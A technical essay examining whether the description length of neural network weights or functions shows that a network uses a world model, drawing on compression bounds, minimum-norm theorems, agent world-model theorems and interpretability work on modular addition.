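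These results have limited bearing on trained networks. The theorem of Liu and Pass concerns uniformly random strings, and trained weights are far from uniformly random. A method that fails on random strings might work well on trained weights, though nobody has proved that one does. Goldberg and colleagues note that the theory doesn't yet give guarantees for concrete large language models. The theorem also concerns someone who has only the string. According to *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026), an efficient procedure can't reliably recover the description "from the input alone". The engineers who trained the network already know one short description of it, the training run, which an outsider with the weights might never find.

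The decompressors researchers use on network weights are fast, so a bound obtained by compression also holds for K^t with a modest t, and for Kt after adding a few dozen bits for the time. Very slow descriptions, such as long training runs or searches over all programs, never affect the measured size. Switching to a time-bounded measure would therefore hardly change a network's measured size.

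## Measuring the function instead of the weights

The other proposed repair ignores the weights and measures K(f), the length of the shortest program that computes the function f. A description of the weights w, combined with the network's code, is a program that computes f. So if the architecture (the number, type and size of the layers) is fixed, K(f) ≤ K(w) + c, where the constant c covers the code. If the architecture can vary, the program also has to state the layer sizes, which usually takes a few dozen bits.

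The converse fails because weights can contain information that doesn't affect any output. For example, if a hidden unit's outgoing weights are all 0, its incoming weights can be anything. If we add a million such units with random incoming weights to a network, K(w) will almost certainly grow by millions of bits while f stays the same.

### What the weights hold beyond the function

Trained networks also contain free information of this kind. For example, a network that adds modulo 113 might have 226 inputs, 512 hidden units and 113 outputs. Each hidden unit has 226 incoming weights, one bias and 113 outgoing weights, which makes 174,080 numbers in all, or about 2.8 million bits at 16 bits each.

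The hidden units can stand in any order, as in the table network. There are 512! orders, and log2(512!) is about 3,875, so recording an arbitrary order takes 3,875 bits that the function doesn't need. That is only about 0.14% of the plain size of the weights, but it is more than twice the length of the 1,700-bit program that generates the whole table network. (If a seed determined the order during training, a description that includes the seed gets the order for nothing. Someone who has only the finished weights has to pay for it.)

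If a unit replaces negative values with 0, we can also double its incoming weights and the constant it subtracts, halve its outgoing weights, and get the same outputs. With eight usable powers of two, this adds 3 bits per unit, or 1,536 bits in total. A unit that outputs 0 for every input in the domain wastes more, since its 113 outgoing weights occupy 1,808 bits and can take any values. Excess precision usually wastes the most bits. If we can round every weight to 8 bits without changing any answer, half of the 2.8 million bits were unnecessary.

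Whether rounding changes the function depends on what we count as its output. Shaw and colleagues define f as the mapping from an input to a list of scores, one for each possible answer. The mapping from an input to only the highest-scoring answer is a different and often much simpler function. Rounding nearly always changes the scores a little, even if the highest-scoring answer stays the same for every input. K(f) could therefore be enormous for the scores when it is tiny for the answers.

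One of the training objectives that Shaw and colleagues study already leaves out some of this free information. It measures how many bits a sender would need to transmit the network to a receiver. The sender chooses a probability distribution for each weight instead of an exact value, and the number of bits depends on how much this distribution differs from a default one that both sides know. A weight that has no effect on the output can keep the default, which adds no bits. The message length is then closer to K(f), though it is still only an upper bound.

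### Smallest networks and shortest programs

The smallest weight norm of any network that computes f is also a property of the function. The weight norm is the sum of |weight|^p over all weights, for some fixed p ≥ 1. Engineers often train with weight decay, which keeps this kind of sum small by shrinking every weight slightly at each step. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that the minimum norm is closely tied to K(f) for one kind of network, a transformer that applies the same layers repeatedly, adding a blank position to its working memory each time, until it halts. Its weights have constant precision, meaning each is a multiple of a fixed step δ and no larger than a fixed maximum.

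Let N(f) be the smallest norm of any such network that computes f, in units of δ^p. The theorem is

N(f) ~ K(f) / log2 K(f),

where ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. It holds for every function from strings to strings that some program computes on all inputs.

The proof turns networks into programs and programs into networks. Suppose a network has k non-zero weights. Each adds at least 1 to the norm, so k is at most the norm. A program can describe the network by listing only these weights, after removing every unit whose incoming weights are all zero. At most about k units remain, so it takes about log2 k bits to specify each weight's column in its matrix. The rows and values take only a constant number of bits per weight. Adding a fixed simulator gives a program of about k log2 k bits. The shortest program for f can't be longer than this, so a network with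 too small a norm could not compute f.

For the other direction, Musat stores a program of n bits in a network by choosing which entries of a square matrix are zero. All the non-zero entries equal δ, so only their positions carry information. A b × b matrix has "b² choose k" ways to place k non-zero entries, and k ≈ n / log2 n entries are enough to represent any n-bit program when n is very large. A small circuit reads the matrix entry by entry and writes the program into the working memory. The rest of the network is a general-purpose computer of fixed size that runs the program on the input.

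The theorem describes a limit, and convergence to it is slow. For an n-bit program, Musat's matrix has about n/(log2 n)² rows. Below 65,536 bits, the matrix has fewer entries than the program has bits, so it can't hold an arbitrary program of that length. For a million-bit program, the construction needs about 375,000 non-zero weights, while the formula gives about 50,000. A better choice of matrix would narrow the gap, but for functions with programs of a few thousand bits, such as modular addition, the theorem gives no useful number.

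Musat also points out that the result concerns the network with the smallest norm, not the one that training reaches. He tried to extend it to networks with random weights, with partly negative results. As networks with independently drawn weights grow larger, either those with a small norm become vanishingly rare or almost every network runs without ever producing an output. The results also apply only to networks that loop and have unlimited memory.

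The loop makes it harder to infer a mechanism from a small norm. A looped network can run for any length of time, so one with a small norm could be running a short, slow program, including one that searches through all other programs. The networks in Musat's proof are interpreters that contain a program, and the theorem holds whether or not that program models anything.

Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, relates ordinary networks without loops to circuits instead of programs. A circuit consists of AND, OR and NOT gates, and its size is the number of gates. Since a circuit has no loops, one that computes the same thing as a million-step program needs roughly a million steps' worth of gates. Slow programs therefore need large circuits, and Jacot says circuit size is a poor substitute for program length when a program's running time is much greater than its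 length.

Jacot considers residual networks, in which each layer adds its result to a running list of numbers. He measures such a network by adding up the sizes of its weights, counting a weight more heavily the more it affects the output. If this sum is R, one can remove all but roughly R²/ε² of the connections while changing the output by at most ε, and the pruned network translates into a circuit of about that size. He also shows how to build a residual network from circuits that approximate a function ever more closely. Going from a circuit to a network and back can square the number of gates, so minimizing R guarantees a circuit with at most about the square of the smallest possible number of gates.

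Jacot's guarantee holds only up to a square, which can be too loose to distinguish an algorithm from a list of answers. A circuit that adds two numbers modulo 113 needs perhaps 150 gates, and the square of 150 is 22,500. One can show by counting circuits that most lists of 12,769 arbitrary answers, one for each pair of numbers, need at least about 3,500 gates. The guarantee therefore probably leaves room for a circuit that stores every sum. Jacot suspects that the worst case arises only for unusually irregular functions. His theorem, like Musat's, is about minima, although he argues that training may approximate a greedy search for small circuits.

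### Estimating the complexity of a function

Nobody can compute K(f) exactly, but for a small domain we can estimate it by listing the outputs for all inputs in a fixed order and compressing the list. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis did this in 2018 for small networks with seven yes/no inputs and one yes/no output, so each function was a string of 128 bits, one for each possible input. They gave the networks random weights and estimated the complexity of each resulting string with a Lempel–Ziv method, which counts the new patterns that appear along the string. Simple strings came up far more often than complex ones. If all 2^128 functions had been equally likely, each network would have had a chance of about 3 in 10^39 of producing any particular one, and almost certainly none would have come up twice.

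Mingard and colleagues (2025) extended this work by using Boolean functions to study how much a preference for simple functions explains the success of trained networks. Musat cites them as finding that random weights favour functions with short programs in networks without loops, in contrast to his own result for networks with loops.

These estimates depend on the compressor and on the order of the list. If we list the sums modulo 113 row by row, each row repeats all but one entry of the row before, shifted by one place. A compressor that copies earlier stretches then needs only one instruction of about 27 bits per row, which shrinks the list from 87,000 bits to a little under 4,000. This compression uses only the shift between rows, not the rule for addition. If we scramble the order, there is almost nothing to copy, although the function is the same. The compressor also has nothing to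 copy in the thousand squares of the falling stone, where no entry occurs twice.

Nobody can list all the outputs of a network that classifies images or continues text, so researchers have to use a sample. Compressing a sample of answers Y for inputs X gives an upper bound on K(Y | X), where K(Y | X) measures how regular those answers are. It gives no upper bound on K(f), because the function may be far more complicated on inputs outside the sample. Compressing the weights does give an upper bound on K(f), which is a reason to go back to the weights even if one cares about the function.

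### The same number for a table and an algorithm

Measuring the function corrects for unit order, weight scale and useless units, but it cannot show which mechanism a network uses. Like K(Y | X), K(f) depends only on inputs and outputs. It is the same for the network that stores a table of sums modulo 113 and the network that computes them with periodic functions, so even a perfect estimate of K(f) could not distinguish them.

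A small K(f) shows that a short model of the function is possible, but the network might compute the function in some other way. In this respect K(f) is a worse guide than K(w), which at least depends on the particular network's weights. Two networks that compute the same function can have different values of K(w), though the difference may come only from the order of the units.

One reply is to widen the domain until a table won't fit in any real network. The table network has one hidden unit for each pair of inputs, so it would need 10^18 units to add two numbers below a billion. A network with 512 hidden units can't work that way, because it must use the same units for vast numbers of different inputs. This argument depends on the number of units in the running network, not on its compressed size, which is tiny for both kinds of network.

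Widening the domain also exposes networks that fit a rule only where they were tested. Shaw and colleagues tested their objective on the simple task of saying whether a row of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. The results for three networks follow, where length is the weights' contribution to their objective.

| Network | Length of the weights | Correct on training rows | Correct on other rows, mostly a test of greater length |
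|---|---|---|---|
| Built by hand, then trained with the description-length objective | about 870 bits | 100% | 100% |
| Random start, same objective | about 2.8 million bits | 100% | 60.4% |
| Random start, ordinary training | not measured | 100% | 56.4% |

All three networks compute the same function on the training rows, so K(f) is also the same there. Their functions differ on longer rows, where the hand-built network is always right and the two that started from random weights do little better than guessing.

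In the limit where the domain contains every string, as in Musat's theorem, no finite table can cover it. But any actual test covers only finitely many strings, and a program can follow a rule up to some length and then break it.

Measuring a function over an unlimited domain still can't distinguish two methods that always give the same output, such as the multiplier and the simulator for the falling stone. A wider domain can rule out a table or show that a network has learned the wrong rule, but it can't show which of several correct methods the network uses.

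### World models recovered from behaviour

Some recent theorems seem to do better, because they recover a model of the environment from an agent's behaviour alone. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an environment with finitely many states, where taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability p. The agent can see the current state, and it can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions. Its policy takes a goal and everything that has happened so far, and returns the next action.

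Each goal is a sequence of steps, such as "reach this state, then take this action, then arrive in that state", or a choice between several sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. Richens and colleagues assume that, for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They show how to estimate every p from the actions the policy would choose.

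The trick is to offer a bet. Fix s, a and s′, and give the agent this goal for some number k:

- start with the move L, and then, of the next 20 times you take a in s, arrive in s′ at most k times, or
- start with the move R, and then arrive in s′ more than k times out of 20.

The agent can't influence how the 20 attempts turn out, so the only decision of interest is its first move. Suppose p is 0.35. The chance of at most 6 arrivals is about 42%, and the chance of at most 7 is about 60%. A perfect agent therefore starts with R for every k up to 6 and with L from 7 on. The switch at 7 out of 20 gives the estimate 0.35. For an imperfect agent, Richens and colleagues prove that the error is at most

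√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With p = 0.35 and δ = 0, this is about 0.07 at depth 101 and 0.02 at depth 1,001. The experiments used random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

The method of Richens and colleagues extracts a list of transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone, so it works even if the weights are secret. They contrast this with research that looks for models in a network's internal activity. They say their theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model, but doesn't prove that the agent uses it, for example to plan. They also find that if an agent only has to care about the immediate result of its next action, its policy may reveal nothing about the probabilities,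 however good the policy is.

### An agent that looks up its bets

The proof uses only the mapping from goals and histories to actions, so it also holds for an agent that looks up its moves in a table. Suppose an environment has 20 states and 5 actions, and each bet covers 50 attempts. There are 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 combinations of s, a and s′, each with 51 possible values of k, which makes 102,000 bets. The agent can store the better first move for each bet in one bit. After that move, it only needs to return to s each time and take action a, which it can do with a second table of 400 entries that gives an action for each current state and target.

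This agent does as well as possible on all 102,000 goals. Richens and colleagues assume competence at every goal up to some depth, but note that their proof needs only a small set of simple goals. Their procedure would therefore recover the 2,000 probabilities from the table to within about 0.02. But the agent doesn't predict anything or compare probabilities while it runs. Whoever filled in the table must have known the probabilities or something equivalent, and the pattern of its entries preserves that information.

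Compressing this table produces something more like a model. The 51 entries for each combination are a run of Rs followed by a run of Ls, so we only need to store the point where they switch. That takes about 5.7 bits per combination, or 11,000 bits instead of 102,000. The switching points are the transition probabilities, rounded to about the nearest fiftieth. An agent that stores them and compares k with the relevant one holds numbers that correspond to the dynamics of the environment, and uses them to choose its move. It still has no way to work out where a sequence of actions would lead. The argument from shortness partly succeeds here, but only because the bets are directly about the probabilities.

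According to *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026), the number of goals of depth n grows doubly exponentially with n. An agent of limited size that is competent at all of them therefore can't store a table with a row for each, just as a small network can't store every sum below a billion. The theorem about recovering probabilities doesn't rule out the table on its own.

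The theorem does have a consequence for length. The recovery procedure is a single fixed program. If we join it to a description of the policy π, we get a description of the estimated probabilities, so

K(estimated probabilities) ≤ K(π) + c,

plus a few bits to state the depth and the size of the environment. If the probabilities are arbitrary, a competent policy can't be short. Conversely, a short and competent policy shows that the environment itself is regular, at least at the precision of the estimate. This holds for lookup tables and planners alike.

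### Memory, chance and hidden states

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a similar result with weaker assumptions. The agent may choose its moves at random with certain probabilities, and it only has to do well on average over the bets. Let q_k be the probability that it bets on "at most k" out of n attempts. The estimate of p is

( (1 − q_0) + (1 − q_1) + … + (1 − q_n) − 1/2 ) / n.

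For the perfect agent with p = 0.35 and n = 20, the terms for k = 0 to 6 are 1 and the rest are 0, so the estimate is 6.5/20 = 0.325. The estimate again uses only the agent's choices, and the same formula works on a table of the probabilities q_k.

Nayebi also covers agents that can't see the full state of the environment and have to remember what has happened. He uses bets on whether a given sequence of actions will lead to certain observations. Suppose two histories end with the same observation but call for opposite bets, with good odds in both cases. An agent whose memory is the same after both histories must often lose one of the two bets. An agent that loses few bets on average must therefore usually have different memories after such histories.

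The result concerns what an agent has to remember, where "memory" means any summary of the history that determines the agent's bets. A table keyed by the whole history meets the condition trivially, because it keeps everything. Nayebi gets a stronger conclusion by assuming that two successful agents remember only the distinctions that matter for confident bets. Their memories must then be the same up to a relabelling. That assumption excludes the table keyed by the whole history, much as a limit on length would. It doesn't exclude a table keyed by the smaller set of memory states, so even two agents with matching memories might use different methods to turn those memories into bets.

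What one can recover from an agent also depends on the questions it is asked. Nayebi shows that if the agent only has to bet on whether an event is more or less likely than not, the same bets can be optimal in two environments with different probabilities. To recover the probabilities, one has to let the agent choose between betting on the event and taking lotteries with various known chances, and see where it switches. More generally, he remarks that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish internal states that the goals never test.

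Cifuentes extends the theorem of Richens and colleagues to agents that can't see the state and may act at random, provided δ is below one half. (An agent with δ = 1/2 could toss a coin for every bet and reveal nothing.) Even if all the states look identical to the agent, its first moves reveal the transition probabilities. After the first move, acting entirely at random is optimal, because the goals have no time limit and the agent will eventually make all the attempts. Cifuentes calls the result somewhat counterintuitive. He explains that the goals refer to the hidden states, so the agent must know the probabilities to choose the right bet, even though it may achieve a goal without noticing.

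An agent that can't tell where it is, and wanders at random after its first move, has a world model only in the sense that someone can work out the transition probabilities from its bets. *General agents contain world models* uses the term in that sense, for any sufficiently accurate approximation of those probabilities. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term surprisingly ambiguous and observes that one can view even an action policy as implicitly containing a model. The theorems don't settle whether an agent has a world model in the strict sense of internal states and steps that it uses to produce its output, since they would be true both of an agent with such a model and of one that looks up its bets.

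## How far trained networks have been compressed

Nearly all the short descriptions so far are of programs written for the purpose or come from theorems about the smallest possible network. Researchers have also compressed networks trained on ordinary tasks, many of them because a short description guarantees something about how the network will perform on data it has never seen.

### From compressed size to a guarantee

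The Occam result for seeds assumed that the program gets every example right. Trained networks make some mistakes, but a similar argument covers them. Suppose that a code for networks, chosen before looking at the data, describes a certain network in ℓ bits. We then draw n examples at random. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the chance that the network's error rate on these examples is more than g below its true error rate is at most e^(−2ng²).

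Training picks the network after seeing the examples, so the guarantee has to hold for every network in the code at once. To achieve this, we allow each network a share δ · 2^(−ℓ) of a total risk δ. By the Kraft–McMillan inequality, the shares add up to at most δ. If we set e^(−2ng²) equal to the share and solve for g, we find that with probability at least 1 − δ, every network satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √( (ℓ ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

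One version of LeNet-5, an early image-recognition network, has 431,000 weights. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images. At 32 bits per weight, the square-root term in the error bound is about 8.9, or 890 percentage points. No error rate exceeds 100%, so the bound is vacuous, meaning it excludes nothing. To reduce that term to 10 points with 95% confidence, we would need to describe the network in about 1,700 bits.

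Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, compressed LeNet-5 with standard tools. They deleted all but 1.5% of its weights, rounded the rest to 16 shared values, and encoded the positions of the remaining weights. This took 8.1 KB, where 1 KB is 8,192 bits. They subtracted 1.88 KB because the network worked almost as well with random noise added to its weights, so part of the stored precision was unnecessary. The remaining 6.23 KB guarantees an error rate of at most 46%, compared with 90% for guessing among ten digits.

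They also compressed a network for ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, from 5.93 MB to an effective 350 KB. The guarantee was an error rate of at most 96.5%, only slightly better than the 99.9% expected from guessing, but it was the first bound for that task below 100%.

### Training in a random subspace

In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) compressed networks to much smaller sizes with a five-step method that restricts the training itself.

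1. Generate random starting weights θ₀ from a seed, along with a matrix P of random numbers that has one row per weight and d columns. Both are almost free to describe.
2. Train only a list w of d numbers, and compute the network's weights as θ = θ₀ + Pw.
3. Round each number in w to one of L shared values, and keep training so that the numbers and the shared values adapt to the rounding.
4. Encode the rounded numbers with arithmetic coding, which spends fewer bits on common values. This takes at most about dH + 2 bits, where H is the average information per number. Listing the shared values takes another 16L bits, and their frequencies take L times log2 d, rounded up.
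5. Add the bits needed to say which d, L and other settings worked best, and a few more to mark where the description ends.

For MNIST the best settings were d = 1,000 and L = 7. A thousand numbers with seven possible values take at most 2,808 bits, the shared values take 112 and the frequencies take 70, so the whole description has about 3,000 bits. This agrees with the reported size of 0.38 KB. Specifying the settings takes fewer than 10 more bits, since there are 720 possible combinations.

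The formula above would add about 13 points to the training error. Lotfi and colleagues get a total of 11.6% with a sharper formula from the PAC-Bayes family, which also covers random choices among many networks. The table compares their results with those of the earlier method. Its third column gives the size of a plain list of the training labels, because a network must be smaller than that list for us to rule out that it stores the answers.

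| Data | Error from guessing | Plain list of labels | Zhou and colleagues: size and bound | Lotfi and colleagues: size and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 90% | 24 KB | 6.23 KB, 46% | 0.38 KB, 11.6% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 90% | 20 KB | 100% | 1.2 KB, 58.2% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 99% | 41 KB | 100% | 4.1 KB, 94.6% |
| ImageNet | 99.9% | about 1,500 KB | 350 KB, 96.5% | 46.3 KB, about 94% |

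All the sizes in the last column are far smaller than the label list, so these networks can't have stored arbitrary labels for their training images. But the guarantees apply to the compressed networks, which can be much less accurate than the ones people use. The ImageNet figures imply that the 46.3 KB network misclassified roughly 70% of its own training images. Lotfi and colleagues leave open whether one can extend the guarantee to the uncompressed network.

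They also tried pruning instead of the random subspace, which is closer to compressing a network after normal training. On CIFAR-10, the pruned network compressed to 57.8 KB and the bound was vacuous. That is almost three times the space needed to list every training label, so the compressed size doesn't rule out that the network stores a table of those labels.

Lotfi and colleagues also report much stronger bounds, such as 16.6% on CIFAR-10 and 40.9% on ImageNet. To get these, they train a network on part of the data and count only the bits that describe how the final network differs from it. The best results came from d = 0, where the two networks are identical. The description is then nearly empty because the trained network's own bits aren't counted, and the bound amounts to testing that network on the remaining images. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that such bounds do not explain generalisation,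 meaning success on new data. For the same reason, the bounds don't help in inferring anything from the length of the weights.

An ordinary test is better than all of these bounds for estimating the error rate alone. With 10,000 fresh images, the measured rate is at most about 1.2 percentage points too low, at 95% confidence, however long the network's description is. The compression bounds are interesting because they connect success on new data to description length.

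### Real labels and shuffled labels

The CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 labels, and a plain list of them takes 20.3 KB. Lotfi and colleagues used networks of various sizes to compress this list. Their best result was 8.6 KB, including both the compressed network and the code that corrects its predictions. With the labels as Y and the images as X, this total is an upper bound on K(Y | X), apart from a constant for the fixed code. The labels are therefore regular, as the first step of the inference concludes.

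Shuffling the labels makes such a saving impossible. Lotfi and colleagues prove this with the counting argument we applied to seeds, since a network together with its corrections is a compressed list of labels. In their experiments with shuffled labels, every choice of d gave a bound of 100%. The network couldn't fit the labels when d was small, and when d was large enough to fit them, the compressed network was longer than the list.

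Zhou and colleagues had tested the same idea by pruning. They trained 56-layer networks on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images, giving random labels to a different fraction of the images for each network. Every network reached 100% training accuracy. The researchers could then delete half of the weights with almost no loss of accuracy, even when all the labels were random. When they deleted more than half, accuracy fell faster for networks trained on more random labels.

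Compression ratios can be misleading. A network that has only memorised noise can still shrink by half, because it had far more weights than it needed to fit the noise. The networks differ only under heavier compression, and then only in degree.

Zhou and colleagues also prove a limit on how far networks can be compressed if they overfit, meaning they do much better on their training examples than on new ones. Anyone can guess whether an example was in the training set by checking whether such a network gets it right. The network must therefore hold information about the set, and the more it overfits, the more bits it needs on average.

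One experiment by Lotfi and colleagues comes closer to testing the second step of the inference, that the network uses the regularity when it runs. They compared a convolutional network with a fully connected one, each with 500,000 weights. A convolutional network slides the same small filters across the whole image, so its code builds in the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together. A fully connected network treats all pixels alike. On normal CIFAR-10 images, the convolutional network had the shorter description and the better bound. When they shuffled the pixels, its description grew so much that its bound became worse than that of the fully connected network, which shuffling did not affect.

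A similar comparison used digits rotated to arbitrary angles. A network with rotational symmetry built into its code was more compressible than one of the same size without it, but the advantage disappeared on upright digits. In both comparisons, the network has a short description because its code already contains a pattern that the data share. We also know from reading the code that the network uses this pattern on every input, but we could not have learned this from the length of its weights.

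### Sending the labels instead of the weights

These methods all need a good code for the weights, and nobody knows how close the existing codes are to the best one. Lotfi and colleagues found that their method gave wider networks somewhat longer descriptions, and so worse generalization bounds, even though wider networks usually do better on new data. Either wider networks have short descriptions that the method misses, or something other than description length explains why they do better.

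Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, describe a way to send a trained network without coding its weights. They imagine that Alice wants to send Bob the labels of a training set, and that Bob already has the images, the network's starting weights and the training procedure. Alice encodes the first block of labels using the untrained network's predictions and sends it. Both then train on that block, and Alice encodes the next block using the trained network's predictions, and so on. The better the predictions, the fewer bits she has to send. At the end, Bob can train on all the labels and obtain the same network as Alice.

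The prequential regret is the length of this message minus the number of bits the final network would need to encode the same labels. Suppose there are 50,000 images in ten classes, sent in ten blocks. The first block of 5,000 labels takes about 16,600 bits if the untrained network gives every class equal probability. If later labels take one bit each on average, the total is about 61,600 bits. Nearly all of this is regret, because the final network predicts its own training labels almost perfectly. With random labels, no network could predict the next block better than chance, and the regret would be about 166,000 bits, the length of the uncompressed label list.

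Yang and colleagues prove that, when the final network fits its training data almost perfectly, the description length of the trained weights is at most the expected regret. This length is measured with the code best suited to the training procedure, given the images. They use this length to derive a guarantee about performance on new data. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the correlation between regret and generalisation error was above 0.9.

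This bound also comes from describing a training run, with the labels compressed as training proceeds. As we have seen, when a rule generates the data, a training run can describe a memorising network almost as briefly as a general one. The regret separates the two better because it depends on how well the network predicts labels it has not yet seen. This also makes the correlation less impressive, since each new block is a small test on fresh data. The regret is evidence about the first step, whether the labels follow a pattern that the training procedure can find, but it does not show how the final network produces its answers.

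### Trained weights against random weights

*Algorithmic Simplification of Neural Networks with Mosaic-of-Motifs* (Bakhtiarifard, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether training makes weights simpler. It divides an estimate of K for the trained weights by the same estimate for the random weights before training. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues estimate K by reducing each weight to one bit, cutting the result into small blocks, and looking up each block in a table. The table comes from running a huge number of tiny programs and recording how often each pattern appears, since patterns that many programs print tend to have low complexity. The estimate is the sum, over all distinct blocks, of the block's table value plus log2 of the number of times it occurs.

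They applied this measure to 200 published image networks and take the result as evidence that training creates repeated structure. But for three networks they trained normally on CIFAR-10, the ratios were 0.96, 0.90 and 1.00. The last, a small vision transformer, got 86.6% of test images right, although its weights were as complex as random ones by this measure. The lowest ratios, 0.01 and 0.02, belonged to heavily restricted networks that got 10.0% and 13.4% right, about as good as guessing. Low complexity alone is therefore very weak evidence of what a network has learned.

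Their main proposal is to divide the weights into short blocks and, during training, force every block to be a copy of one of k motifs. A description then needs only the motifs and a list of which motif goes where. For the network ResNet20, they used blocks of two weights, or 64 bits, and allowed one motif for every 20 blocks. The motifs take up 3.2 bits per block and the list takes up 13, so the description is about a quarter as long as the original weights. Accuracy fell slightly, from 92.2% to 91.6%.

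Unlike the estimated ratio, this description is enough to rebuild the weights. But ResNet20 has about 270,000 weights, so a quarter of their original size is still about 2.2 million bits, while a list of the 47,500 training labels takes only about 158,000. The compressed network is much longer than the list of labels, so the first step of the argument doesn't apply.

The group's next paper, *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), replaces the one-bit measure with one that rounds each weight to 8 bits. The first bits of all weights form one bit plane, the second bits another, and so on. The new measure is the sum of the estimated algorithmic complexities of the eight planes. The group trained fully connected networks with 0.6 to 13.7 million weights on between 100 and 40,000 pictures of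 clothing. As the amount of training data and the accuracy rose, the estimated complexity fell relative to that of random weights, and for the largest network it reached about 5% of the estimate for random weights. Neither the one-bit measure nor compressed size under the general-purpose compressor gzip was meaningfully related to accuracy.

In 100 published networks, the most significant bits of the weights were always simpler than those of random weights, while the lowest bits looked random. Similarly, in five networks trained on ImageNet, only about the top five of 16 bit positions showed much structure, and rounding the weights to between 4 and 6 bits did little damage to accuracy. The remaining bits are mostly information that the function doesn't need.

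When one network began to overfit, its estimated complexity rose. Another network learned a modular arithmetic task with the prime 97. It fitted its training examples within a few epochs (passes through the data), but only began to answer new ones correctly after about 1,000. The estimate stayed high in between, fell once the network generalised, and kept falling afterwards. The estimate can therefore distinguish memorising from finding a rule within a single run, which the length of a description of the training run could not do.

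A low value does not show that a network uses an algorithm. The table network for sums modulo 113 looks up every answer, yet by this measure it would be far simpler than most trained networks. About 99% of its 4.34 million weights are zero and the rest form a regular pattern, so nearly all of its blocks would be identical.

The estimate also falls short as a measure of K because it leaves out where the blocks go. It counts each different block once and adds a little for repeats, which isn't enough information to rebuild the weights. The largest blocks in the table are 4 × 4 bits, so there are only 65,536 of them. A random plane of 13.7 million bits almost certainly needs close to 13.7 million bits to describe, and the formula would reach that total only if it counted about 209 bits for each different 16-bit block. Its values for large networks are therefore much too low, and a small value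 doesn't prove that a short program exists, whereas a small compressed file does. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues recognise that the estimate becomes uninformative once almost every possible block has appeared, and argue that using separate bit planes delays this compared with using one long string.

### From generalisation to mechanism

The bounds by Zhou, Lotfi and Yang concern a network's accuracy on new examples. They depend only on the network's description length, its training error and the number of training examples. Two networks with the same three values get the same guarantee, even if one calculates its answers and the other looks them up.

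We can check this with the table network. Suppose somebody fixes a programming language in advance, draws 3,831 sums modulo 113 at random, and finds that the network from the ten-line program gets all of them right. For a 1,700-bit program, the Occam result guarantees with 95% confidence that the error rate on other sums is at most 31%. The true error rate is zero, so the guarantee is correct. But the network is a lookup table, and it does well on new sums because the person who wrote the program knew the rule.

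Training probably doesn't produce tables like that, because it uses only the training examples. A trained network that succeeds on new examples can't simply have stored its training answers, so its outputs must depend on what the new inputs have in common with the old ones. So for trained networks, success on new data supports a weak form of the second step, that the network uses some regularity when it runs.

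The regularity may still have little to do with what we think the network has learned. Suppose that most photographs of cows in a collection show grass. A network that detects grass and answers "cow" has a short description and does well on new photographs from the same collection. The bound guarantees this performance, but only for new examples from the same source as the training examples. The network fails on photographs of cows on a beach, which the bound doesn't cover. The networks that Shaw and colleagues trained from random weights failed in a similar way on longer rows of 0s and 1s.

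Changing the source of the examples can expose such a wrong rule, but it can't distinguish the multiplier for the falling stone from the simulator. Both can have descriptions short enough for a strong guarantee. The third step, from using a regularity to modelling the environment, depends on the difference between the two. None of the compression experiments tests for it, because they measure weights, labels and error rates, and don't compare a network's internal states with states of the thing it predicts.

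## What has been found inside trained networks

To learn how a network reaches its answers, researchers study its activations, the numbers its units output while it processes an input. They usually use a probe, a small model trained to predict some fact from the activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the fact, but the network may not use it. A stronger test is to edit the activations so that they encode something else and check whether the network's output changes to match. Researchers can use these methods to test directly whether a network uses a regularity and whether that regularity belongs to the environment.

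### Adding by turning a circle

The best-understood case is modular addition. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, took apart small transformers that had learned it and found that they add by rotating a point around a circle. For sums modulo 113, the network uses a few whole numbers k, called frequencies, and does the following for each:

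1. It represents x by the cosine and sine of the angle a = 2πkx/113, which fix a point on a circle, and represents y in the same way by an angle b.
2. It finds the point for the angle a + b from the identities cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b and sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b.
3. It gives every possible answer z the score cos(2πk(x + y − z)/113).

The network adds up the scores over all frequencies and picks the answer with the highest total. The right answer scores 1 at every frequency, because x + y − z is then 0 or 113, and 113 steps make a whole number of turns. One frequency isn't enough in practice, because wrong answers can score almost as high. For 5 + 9 with k = 1, the right answer 14 scores 1, but 15 scores 0.998. With k = 20, 15 scores 0.44, and the closest competitor is 31, which scores 0.59 with k = 1. Adding the scores from both frequencies therefore separates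 14 more clearly from 15 and 31. Nanda and colleagues tested this account by examining the weights and activations and by deleting frequencies from the network's calculation.

This network handles all 12,769 pairs with the same few circles, unlike the table network for the same sums, so it uses the regularity in its answers. Whether it has a world model depends on what we take the environment to be. If the sums describe a dial with 113 marks, the angle corresponds to the position of the hand, and adding angles corresponds to turning the hand.

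Nanda and colleagues also split training into three phases. The network first memorises its examples, then gradually forms the circles while keeping the memorised answers, and finally loses those answers. In the middle phase it has two mechanisms, so any measurement of the length of its weights covers both.

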